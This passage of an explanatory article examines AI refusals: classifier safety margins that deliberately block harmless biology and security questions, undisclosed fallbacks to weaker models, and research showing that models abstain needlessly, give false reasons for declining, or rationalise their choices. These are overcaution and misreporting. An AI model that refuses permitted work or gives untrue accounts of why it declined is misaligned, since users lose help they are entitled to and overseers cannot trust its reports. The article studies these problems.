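Scores fall more on longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, while Fable 5 with its classifiers scored 84.3%. If the whole difference came from the 20.9% of attempts in which Opus 4.8 took over, each switch lowered the chance of success by about 18 percentage points. Random variation between runs could explain part of the difference.

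Even the disclosed fallback to another model was not always easy to see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing. A developer can therefore disclose a switch without most users noticing it.

### Harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose

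Many of these blocks were by design. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, the company said it sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. It wants to block the prohibited and high-risk groups, but it also applies what it calls a "safety margin", which blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The margin catches a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

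The notice "The check may be mistaken" suggests that something went wrong. If a request fell inside the margin, the classifier worked as its designers intended, and a more accurate notice would be "We block many harmless questions on this subject so that we catch the dangerous ones." Reporting an error helps only if the company agrees that there was one, so a user whose request fell inside the margin may do better to apply for one of the programmes that give vetted professionals wider access.

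Anthropic blurs the distinction by using "false positive" in two senses. In its account of the safety margin, the term includes harmless requests that the margin catches. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives more narrowly, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and mentions separately that the classifiers will still block some benign uses out of caution. Under this definition, false positives could fall while just as many people had harmless requests blocked. According to the card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

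In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

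Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that the first classifier diverted. These included everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. A user who was told in June that a safety check had flagged such a question learned almost nothing about the question, because the check flagged nearly everything on the subject.

The update should help the nurse with many clinical questions, but perhaps not with the one about a lethal dose. Anthropic still counts toxicology among the subjects that can be used for both good and harm, and requests about them now go to Opus 5.

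### Reasons that a program can read

Anthropic's API now gives developers more detail about refusals than it once did. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic showed a response marked only "refusal" and suggested rephrasing the request. Newer models can return one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The documentation lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among these models, but not Fable 5.2, so the same categories may not apply to it. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes that model as Anthropic's most capable for technical work.

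A category of this kind records the trigger, so the developer can tell the user what it was without relying on a language model's guess. Anthropic also distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model. Both are labeled "refusal", and the category identifies the classifier responsible.

The one-line explanation that accompanies the category is less careful. Anthropic's example reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", which implies that the user broke the rules. Anthropic tells developers in the same documentation that harmless security work can trigger this category. It also advises them to show users the explanation, which conveys suspicion without that caveat.

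Anthropic has given several reasons for its rule on AI development. The API documentation cites the company's commercial terms, which restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. In the system card, the company says it worries about speeding up developers who lack adequate safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic's safeguards also protect an American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. These may all be genuine motives, but a classifier's score triggered the refusal. Users who think the classifier misread their request need to know only which rule it applied, while those who think the rule is unfair also need to know the motives.

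Something other than the user's message may cause a block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results. "Your question was flagged" could therefore be false, and "something in this conversation was flagged" would be safer. A developer's instructions can also cause a block. According to Anthropic, a tool description that asks the model to write out its reasoning may be enough, and the user can't see or change that text.

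The help page describes fairly complete notice. The app tells users when the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation and they can edit it or send it to a weaker model. They can also report a block that seems wrong. Anthropic says that editing the earlier message often helps.

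Developers who build on the API can accidentally fail to tell users that a weaker model is answering. After a fallback, the API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. The responses to these messages have no marker for a switch, because no model declined them. Each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it, but users won't see a notice if the developer shows one only when the marker appears.

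The response doesn't include the classifier's error rate for the flagged category, which would be useful. Anthropic charges for requests it refuses before any output if they fall under biology, AI development or the extraction of reasoning. It says it measures few false positives in these categories, as of September 2026, and that charging makes mass attempts to defeat the safeguards more expensive. The company has thus compared its classifiers' error rates across categories. If it sent the error rate along with each category, a developer could tell the user how likely the flag was to be wrong, which a classifier's score alone doesn't show.

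### What complaints can and cannot show

A single verifiable complaint is enough to prove that a failure happens. The complaint about "What is protein?" is a good example because the question was plainly harmless and the writer recorded both the switch and the later correction. Complaints also show problems that a refusal rate doesn't measure, such as lost work.

User complaints are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) gathers complaints about Google's Gemini app after an update in late August. Users said the app had begun to block fiction that mentioned blood, and that some blocks deleted a whole conversation. One reported that it flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a possible "security risk". The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell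 from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

The article is anonymous and should carry little weight. It dates a main piece of its evidence, one user's series of 26 tests, to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. The first date is before the update, and the second is after the article was published. Even if every complaint is accurate, nobody knows how many requests went through without trouble, and an update can lower an app's rating for reasons unrelated to its filters. The complaints make it plausible that Gemini blocked some harmless requests, but they can't establish that it blocked more than before or that the stated "security risk" was the actual trigger.

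Judging safeguards by the number of complaints also favours those that users can't see. A company that did so would conclude that secretly weakening answers worked best. A paragraph in the system card prompted the protest against Fable 5's hidden safeguard; users hadn't started it by noticing worse answers. Without that paragraph, there might have been no protest. The open classifiers, by contrast, drew complaints when they visibly blocked harmless questions.

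Developers can measure the error rate directly, because they have the flagged requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. If reviewers judged a random sample of 400 flagged requests from one category, they could estimate the share of harmless ones to within about five percentage points. The company could then put that figure in the notice.

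## Tests of whether the stated reason is the real one

A user who is told that a question about file formats was a possible "security risk" cannot tell whether a security filter really stopped it. Telling a faithful explanation from a rationalised one requires a check that developers and researchers can do. If the system recorded what made it decline, they can compare the explanation with the record. If it kept no record, they can change the request and see whether the assistant still declines.

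### Rationalised explanations in people and models

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, cites a later experiment in which researchers handed people a photo of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice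 they had not made.

Language models can also give reasons that are not the real ones. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but justified it with arguments about the subject matter. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question had clearly changed the answer, the reasoning often did not mention the hint.

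An assistant is especially likely to rationalise when a user asks why an outside classifier blocked an earlier message, because the assistant never received the classifier's score.

### Models that abstain and blame the question

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides the most direct evidence about declining. The researchers gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic puzzles, each a list of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. The models averaged 79.4% accuracy. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, although every puzzle still had a definite answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell to 59.5%.

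The models chose the third option nearly as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". This suggests that the models abstained partly because a spare option was available. The puzzle mattered too, because they abstained on 85.1% of a separate set of puzzles that had no answer. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers made little difference.

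Ling and colleagues then went back to the puzzles on which the models had wrongly abstained, and ran two follow-up tests.

In one, they removed the "Unknown" option and asked again. The models now got 66.1% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models did not know all of these answers. If α is the share they knew, and they guessed evenly on the rest, then

α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.661, which gives α ≈ 0.32

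The models could solve about a third of the puzzles on which they had abstained. The share ranged from about 5% for one model on the harder set of puzzles to 67% for another combination of model and puzzle set.

In the other test, the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because the puzzle was too difficult and they gave up, or because there was too little information for anyone to answer it. The models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of puzzles. That reason was always false because every puzzle had an answer, including those the model could not solve.

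A model can be wrong about the puzzle and still give a faithful account of why it abstained. In one example, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts to prove "Kendra is presidential". When "Unknown" was available, it overlooked part of the chain, wrote that no fact supported the conclusion, and abstained. Its claim that the information was insufficient was false but matched its written reasoning. The models also couldn't say the extra option caused them to abstain, because neither of the two reasons offered mentioned it. The experiment shows more clearly that a model's own account isn't enough to tell whether it failed to solve a question or nobody could solve it. A user who is told that a question can't be answered will probably stop looking, but might have asked elsewhere if the model had said it couldn't work out the answer.

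Ling and colleagues go further and argue that the models' reasoning had often reached the right answer before the last layers of the network overrode it. The evidence is weak. A separate program extracted the conclusion from the written reasoning behind each abstention, and found that 40.6% pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, which the researchers admit is no better than an even split. In one case, the model wrote that "Jack is an iPhone" did not follow from the facts. They count this as finding the statement false, but it fits "unknown" just as well.

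Two other details limit the main result. The prompt that removed the option also told the model to pay more attention and said that reasoning could settle the puzzle, and these additions may have produced some of the improvement. The researchers also say that the models, which ran on a partner company's computers, performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact percentages may not hold for products. In the open Gemma models, training to follow instructions increased wrongful abstention in the two smaller sizes but made little difference in the two larger ones.

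### Does the stated reason do any work?

Rastogi's own experiment tests the reasons models give for rejecting an option. Six open models answered questions such as which of two films had the director who died later, choosing from a list of films or people with a short profile of each. Each model then had to name an option it had ruled out and identify what was missing from the profile. One Llama model ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence that gave a date of death and asked the question afresh, and the model switched to that film. The date was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not cause a switch.

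In that example the stated reason clearly mattered. The overall results are less clear:

| Test | Questions | Switched only with the missing fact | Switched only with the unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | About 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | About 310 | 10 | 6 |
| First three models, six options | About 550 | 32 | 15 |

Only the first row is statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In that row, supplying the missing fact produced just 18 more switches than the unrelated sentence did, or about 5% of the questions. If a missing fact were usually the whole reason for a rejection, supplying it should have changed far more choices. The models may have had other reasons, or the stated one may have played no part. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

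In the strongest result, from the test with six options, Rastogi added the same unrelated sentence either to the rejected option or to one the model had never mentioned. The model changed its choice more often when the sentence was added to the rejected option, by 36 cases to 9. Any edit to a close rival can change a decision, so an experiment that edits a request needs a comparison with an irrelevant edit in the same place.

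About 32% of the model's specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile contained the fact reported as missing. Developers could check refusals for the same kind of error without knowing what triggered them. If an assistant cites "the weapon you describe" as its reason for declining and the user described no weapon, the explanation is false.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for rationalisation in AI judges, models that developers use to compare other models' work. Five small open models decided which of two summaries was better and explained why. In most of the tests the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The researchers hid these labels, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless badges.

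The judges rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, where 0 means identical. That is implausibly large, because texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5 by their formula. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. The wording did not clearly follow the labels. On a score where 1 means that every explanation leaned towards the side the label favoured and 0 means that every one leaned the other way, the highest average was about 0.43. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The results are reasonable evidence that the explanations were unstable, but weaker evidence that the judges invented reasons to suit the labels.

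When Tapwal and colleagues told the judges that the labels had been swapped, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes with supporting quotations first, then score the summaries from those notes alone. The note-writing judges also correctly called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. Making a model commit to its evidence before it decides may therefore reduce rationalising. An assistant could do this for refusals that its own model decides on, but not for those caused by a probe, which can stop a reply whatever the model has written.

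### Comparing the stated reason with the log

The most reliable check is to compare the reason the assistant gave the user with the cause the system recorded. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have no gold standard for faithfulness when they don't know the true basis of a model's decision. If a classifier caused the refusal, the developer does know the basis, because the system can log the classifier's decision.

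For each refusal, the log should list the policy category and every component that crossed its threshold. People who haven't seen the log then sort the stated reasons into the same categories. In an invented example, an assistant declines 200 requests, some because of a classifier, some because of low confidence in the answer, and some because of an instruction from the operator (the business that runs the product).

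| Trigger in the log | Requests declined | Stated reason matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Low confidence | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Operator's instruction | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 136 | 68% |

The assistant gives the right reason in 68% of cases overall, but the wrong one in four out of five cases when the operator's instruction is the trigger. The overall figure is also only eight percentage points higher than that of an assistant that blamed the classifier every time, without any information about the cause, which would be right in 120 of the 200 cases, or 60%.

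The third row has only 30 cases, so its true rate could be from about 10% to 37%, which is still far below the other two. The operator may have told the assistant to keep its instructions confidential. That would justify saying "I can't discuss the reason", but not blaming a safety check.

The developer should also calculate how often each stated reason is true, since that is what matters to the user reading it. If all 34 wrong explanations in the second and third rows blamed a classifier, 124 users would read that a safety check had flagged their request. This would be true for 90 of them, or 73%. The other 34 might report a false positive even though no check had flagged their request.

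*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that is probably the closest published example of such a test. The experiment scored models' explanations of a simulated gate, which allows or blocks the use of software tools, against the exact reasons for each decision. None of the developers' documents discussed so far reports such a comparison for a working assistant, although a developer that logs its classifiers' decisions already has half of the data needed.

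The log records which component fired but not what in the request raised the score, so it can't confirm an explanation like "because you mentioned a drug and a quantity". It also has no entry for a refusal that the model learned in training. In both cases, researchers have to test variations of the request.

### Removing the cited factor

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version of the experiment, which also serves as a training signal. Researchers change one factor in the request, then record whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor.

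| | The explanation cites the factor | The explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | The stated reason mattered | The explanation omits a cause |
| The decision stays the same | The stated reason may have done nothing | The explanation is consistent with the result |

Suppose an assistant declines to help a tenant get around a landlord's rule and warns of legal trouble. Researchers could test whether legal risk was the real reason by adding to the request that a court has ruled tenants may ignore the rule. As a control, they would write a third version that adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Because a model's replies vary by chance, they would send each version 100 times. If the assistant refuses the original 90 times, the control 86 times and the version without legal risk 84 times, the warning was probably a rationalisation. If it refuses the version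 without legal risk only 30 times, legal risk was a large part of the cause.

The check can also find causes that an explanation leaves out. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) varied the details of medical questions and compared the effect on models' answers with the reasons the models gave. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected a Claude model's answers more than any other detail, with an effect of 0.32 against 0.10 for the next largest. Its explanations always mentioned vital signs, such as pulse, but never mental state. A doctor who relied on them would have looked for errors in how the model used vital signs rather than mental state.

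When a probe or classifier made the decision, the developer can apply the same method to its score. If a programmer's message scores 0.91 but only 0.12 after the developer deletes the strings that identify versions of the code, those strings raised the score. The assistant could then name them without guessing. This check takes little compute because it needs no new reply from the assistant, and the same text always gets the same score.

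*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a stated reason could mean. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the decision. It is sufficient if the decision stays the same when researchers keep that factor and remove the other information they can change. The paper applies both tests to models that recommend advisers to clients and models that judge whether prompts are harmful. The tests disagree whenever a request has more than one thing wrong with it.

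### When two triggers each suffice

A nurse asks a hospital's assistant what dose would be lethal. A classifier flags the question, and the hospital has also told the assistant never to discuss doses. Either the flag or the instruction would be enough to make the assistant decline.

| Classifier's flag | Hospital's instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Declines |
| Removed | Present | Declines |
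| Present | Removed | Declines |
| Removed | Removed | Answers |

When either of two factors would be enough to make the assistant decline, removing one at a time doesn't change the outcome, so the test wrongly implies that neither mattered. The assistant can therefore fail the test even if the reason it gave was true.

The check fails because it relies on the "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that people often want to call something a cause even when it fails this test, and treats two events as causes when either alone would have been enough to produce the result. By that standard, an assistant that mentions only the classifier gives the nurse a true but incomplete explanation.

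*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this situation, called overdetermination, from preemption. Two fatal shots that hit at the same moment overdetermine a death. In preemption, one cause stops the other from operating. If the classifier blocks the nurse's question before the model reads it, the hospital's instruction has no effect, although it would have led to the same refusal. The removal check gives the same result in both situations. A log shows the difference if it records every trigger that operated, not just the first.

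Researchers without a log can remove factors in combination. Three possible factors give 7 combinations to remove, but ten give 1,023, and each needs repeated runs. Testing whether one factor is sufficient takes fewer runs. If the assistant still declines when the classifier's flag is the only trigger left, the flag was enough on its own. However, removing the rest of a request can leave a bare or unnatural question, which a model may decline for a new reason.

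### True reasons that don't help the user

Arunkumar V studied what happens to people who act on an explanation for a refusal when several reasons apply. Fixed rules for food aid, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems determined the refusals, and language models only wrote the explanations. This resembles an assistant explaining an outside classifier's decision, except that these rules are explicit and anyone can work out the exact reasons.

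In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, an open model, gave only the assets as the reason. This explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

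Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The change must leave the goal alone, since asking for something else isn't a way of getting what one wanted. A reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal, whatever the other facts are. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the reasons, leaving out any facts that define the goal, and Δ for the cited facts that the person may change. If the goal alone doesn't guarantee refusal, Proposition 1 states that

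the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if Δ contains at least one fact from every Rᵢ

The proof has two cases. If Δ contains no fact from some reason, that reason stays intact and guarantees another refusal. If Δ contains a fact from every reason, the unchanged facts don't include any complete reason. They therefore can't guarantee refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval. For the family, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂. So when the reasons have no facts in common, an explanation that gives only one of them always fails.

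This was the normal situation in six of the seven rule systems. When two or more reasons applied, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of refusals. Twenty models then wrote explanations for a sample of refusals that had more than one reason:

| Models | Share of explanations that were recourse-valid |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

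Stronger models, and open models that reasoned before answering, did much better. But with four or more reasons, six of the nine reasoning or leading commercial models fell below 80%. These figures don't measure how often real applicants get useless explanations, because the sample came from every possible combination of facts, not from actual applications.

Checking whether an explanation is true doesn't show whether acting on it would prevent another refusal. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person with another refusal. AI judges rated the reasons highly for correctness in 84% to 89% of cases, and their ratings were barely different for useful and useless explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time. Developers who test explanations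 should therefore check whether acting on them would work, as well as whether they are true.

A recourse-valid explanation has to cite the right facts, but it may still suggest the wrong change to them. In a separate test, 13 models addressed the applicant directly, and Arunkumar V applied exactly the changes the models proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid.

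Asking the model to list every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. But the model needs to see the rules. Without them, the best open model's share fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An assistant that has to explain a classifier it can't inspect has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because a classifier's score isn't based on written rules that the assistant could guess.

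If the hospital's assistant tells the nurse only about the classifier, the nurse might apply for the wider access that some developers give to vetted professionals, then find that the hospital's instruction still blocks the answer. Saying "A safety check flagged this, and this service doesn't discuss doses" would save the nurse that effort. If listing every reason would help an attacker, the assistant could still say that more than one restriction applies, so the user knows that resolving one may not be enough.

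### Do faithfulness tests suit a model's explanations of itself?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are not suitable for the explanations that language models give of their own decisions. Most of the tests change the input and watch the output, and this makes three assumptions that may not hold:

- Two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. But one model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt.
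- A model treats similar inputs alike unless its reasoning has changed. But removing a comma can change a model's answer.
- Each part of the input makes its own separate contribution. But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still judge a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

They add that an edited prompt can look unnatural, and that this alone can cause a refusal, which is a serious problem in tests of refusals. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether an explanation helps people make good decisions.

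The first two objections call for better experiments. Researchers can repeat each prompt to measure chance variation, and make irrelevant edits to measure the effect of editing itself. In the tenant's case, a fall from 90 refusals to 30 would be much larger than a fall from 90 to 86 caused by an irrelevant sentence. The third objection partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, this can count as evidence against the explanation. It is not proof, because, as the nurse's case shows, another cause may remain that is enough to produce the same answer.

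The three objections don't apply to the comparison with a log, because it doesn't edit the request. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so an explanation must be true as well as useful. The family's wasted second application shows why both are necessary.

Researchers can also test explanations without artificial edits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar real case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made yes-or-no judgments about matters such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide about a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible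 improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of their errors, and the score is 25%. The models' actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Their own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that the models had some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacked.

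Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Other evidence suggests that models' explanations carry some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and AI judges predict what a model would do, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers built the test cases. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models are better at finding edits that change their own decisions. It also found that one prompting method made explanations more humanlike but less faithful,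 so a developer who makes explanations read better could also make them less faithful.

These experiments cover ordinary judgments, not refusals, and a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation names the real cause. If an assistant tells the nurse "My guidelines don't allow me to give lethal doses", the nurse can correctly predict that it will decline the next question about a lethal dose. The prediction would be right even if a probe blocked both answers and the model would otherwise have given them. Only the log, or an experiment that switches off the probe or alters the model's activations, can show that the guideline was not the trigger.

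## Can a model report the signal that made it decline?

Users can ask the assistant why it declined, though they can't read a developer's log or alter the model's activations. The answer can be informative only if the model has some access to the cause, which depends on where the signal arose.

An outside classifier computes its score separately from the model's network, so the model can't introspect on the score and can report only what the system includes in its input.

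The question is open only for signals in the model's own activations. These include any tendency to refuse learned in training, and the activations that a probe reads. The probe's score and threshold are outside the model, so the model could at most report the state that raised the score.

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, some of the cause can also appear in that text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that this reasoning influences the decision in four open models. When they held the reasoning fixed, the model's choice between refusing and answering varied much less from one attempt to the next. A developer can compare the model's stated reason with the written reasoning without relying on the model's introspection.

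### What a refusal looks like inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the activations. Researchers look for directions, which are patterns of higher and lower activations that accompany some concept or behaviour. They can measure how strongly a direction is present, or steer the model by adding more of that direction and see what changes.

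In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When they added it while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too. Asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide the information because "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also wrote that poses can strain the body.

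In the yoga example, the researchers caused the refusal and the model attributed it to a danger. This looks like a clear case of rationalising, but the stated reason may match the model's internal state, even though it is wrong about yoga. Arditi and colleagues derived the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so adding it may have made the model treat yoga as harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether judging a request harmful and refusing it are the same thing inside a model. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request. The activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt.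 Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused tended to fall near other harmless requests at the end of the request, but near refused ones at the end of the prompt.

The researchers then steered models along each direction, and either one made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, they also asked the models whether the request could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

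The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction does more than produce refusals. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because a refusal might also contain that word. In comments on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers say they designed the task so that the two directions would push towards opposite answers. The refusal direction may therefore have produced "No" directly, whatever the model's assessment of harm. The researchers also say that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a steered model sometimes declines instead of answering the question.

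Later work on other models supports the separation between harm and refusal. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the signal for harm is strongest in the middle layers and the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late ones. The similarity between the two does not exceed 0.10 at any layer. Models also differ in what their refusals respond to. Of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice*, two appear to respond to harm and one to moral content more broadly, while the results for the fourth are unclear.

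This matters because harm is the reason assistants give most often. If a model represents the nurse's question about a lethal dose as harmless but refuses anyway, the explanation "This could hurt someone" misreports the model's assessment and casts suspicion on the nurse. Even if the model represents the question as harmful, the explanation is faithful only if that representation caused the refusal.

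### When the reason enters

A model that declines also has to convey whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two cases using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt where the model should abstain, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, one it should refuse, such as a request for a real person's private number, and two similar prompts it should answer.

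The directions for abstaining and for refusing had a similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models at the layer where they matched best. The component that distinguishes abstentions from refusals became prominent only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to declining, then specifies whether the reason is lack of knowledge or safety.

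If they are right, the network is already heading towards "I can't help" before the reason is explicit. The reason may still be true, since the same feature of the request may have produced both. The order is also less clear than the name suggests. Probes detected some differences between abstentions and refusals from the early layers on. Son and colleagues also did not scale their measure for the size of the activations, which often grow in later layers, so it may exaggerate how late the reason appears.

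Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that the stated reason can depend on which direction is active. They derived 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline. Adding any of them usually made models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, but the wording differed. For each direction, they took 25 harmful requests that the model already refused, steered the model, and had another language model sort the reasons it gave. These are the most common results for four of the directions:

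| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Requests for help with crime | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |

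In one example, a user asks how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction from incomplete requests, the reply begins "I can't understand what you're saying", although the question is clear. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, the assistant says it is not capable of stealing, which the user didn't ask it to do.

Changing the model's internal state changed these stated reasons, so they depend causally on that state. But they are still false, which means a useful definition of introspection must require more than causal dependence.

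### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state. Suppose an assistant tells the nurse, "I declined because I judged your question harmful."

- **Accuracy:** the description must be true. The model must in fact have represented the question as harmful, and this must have led it to decline.
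- **Grounding:** the description must depend on the state. If the model had not represented the question as harmful, it would have said something else.
- **Internality:** the influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. A model that reads its previous reply, sees a refusal and works out that it must have judged the question harmful is doing what any reader could do.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely turn the state into words. A planted impulse to say "harmful" could produce the nurse's explanation without any such recognition.

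In the experiment by Joad and colleagues, the claim that the user's request was unclear meets the grounding criterion but not the accuracy criterion. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

### Planting a known state

A researcher can check a model's description only against a state that is already known. In concept injection, the researcher therefore plants one. Lindsey's procedure has five steps:

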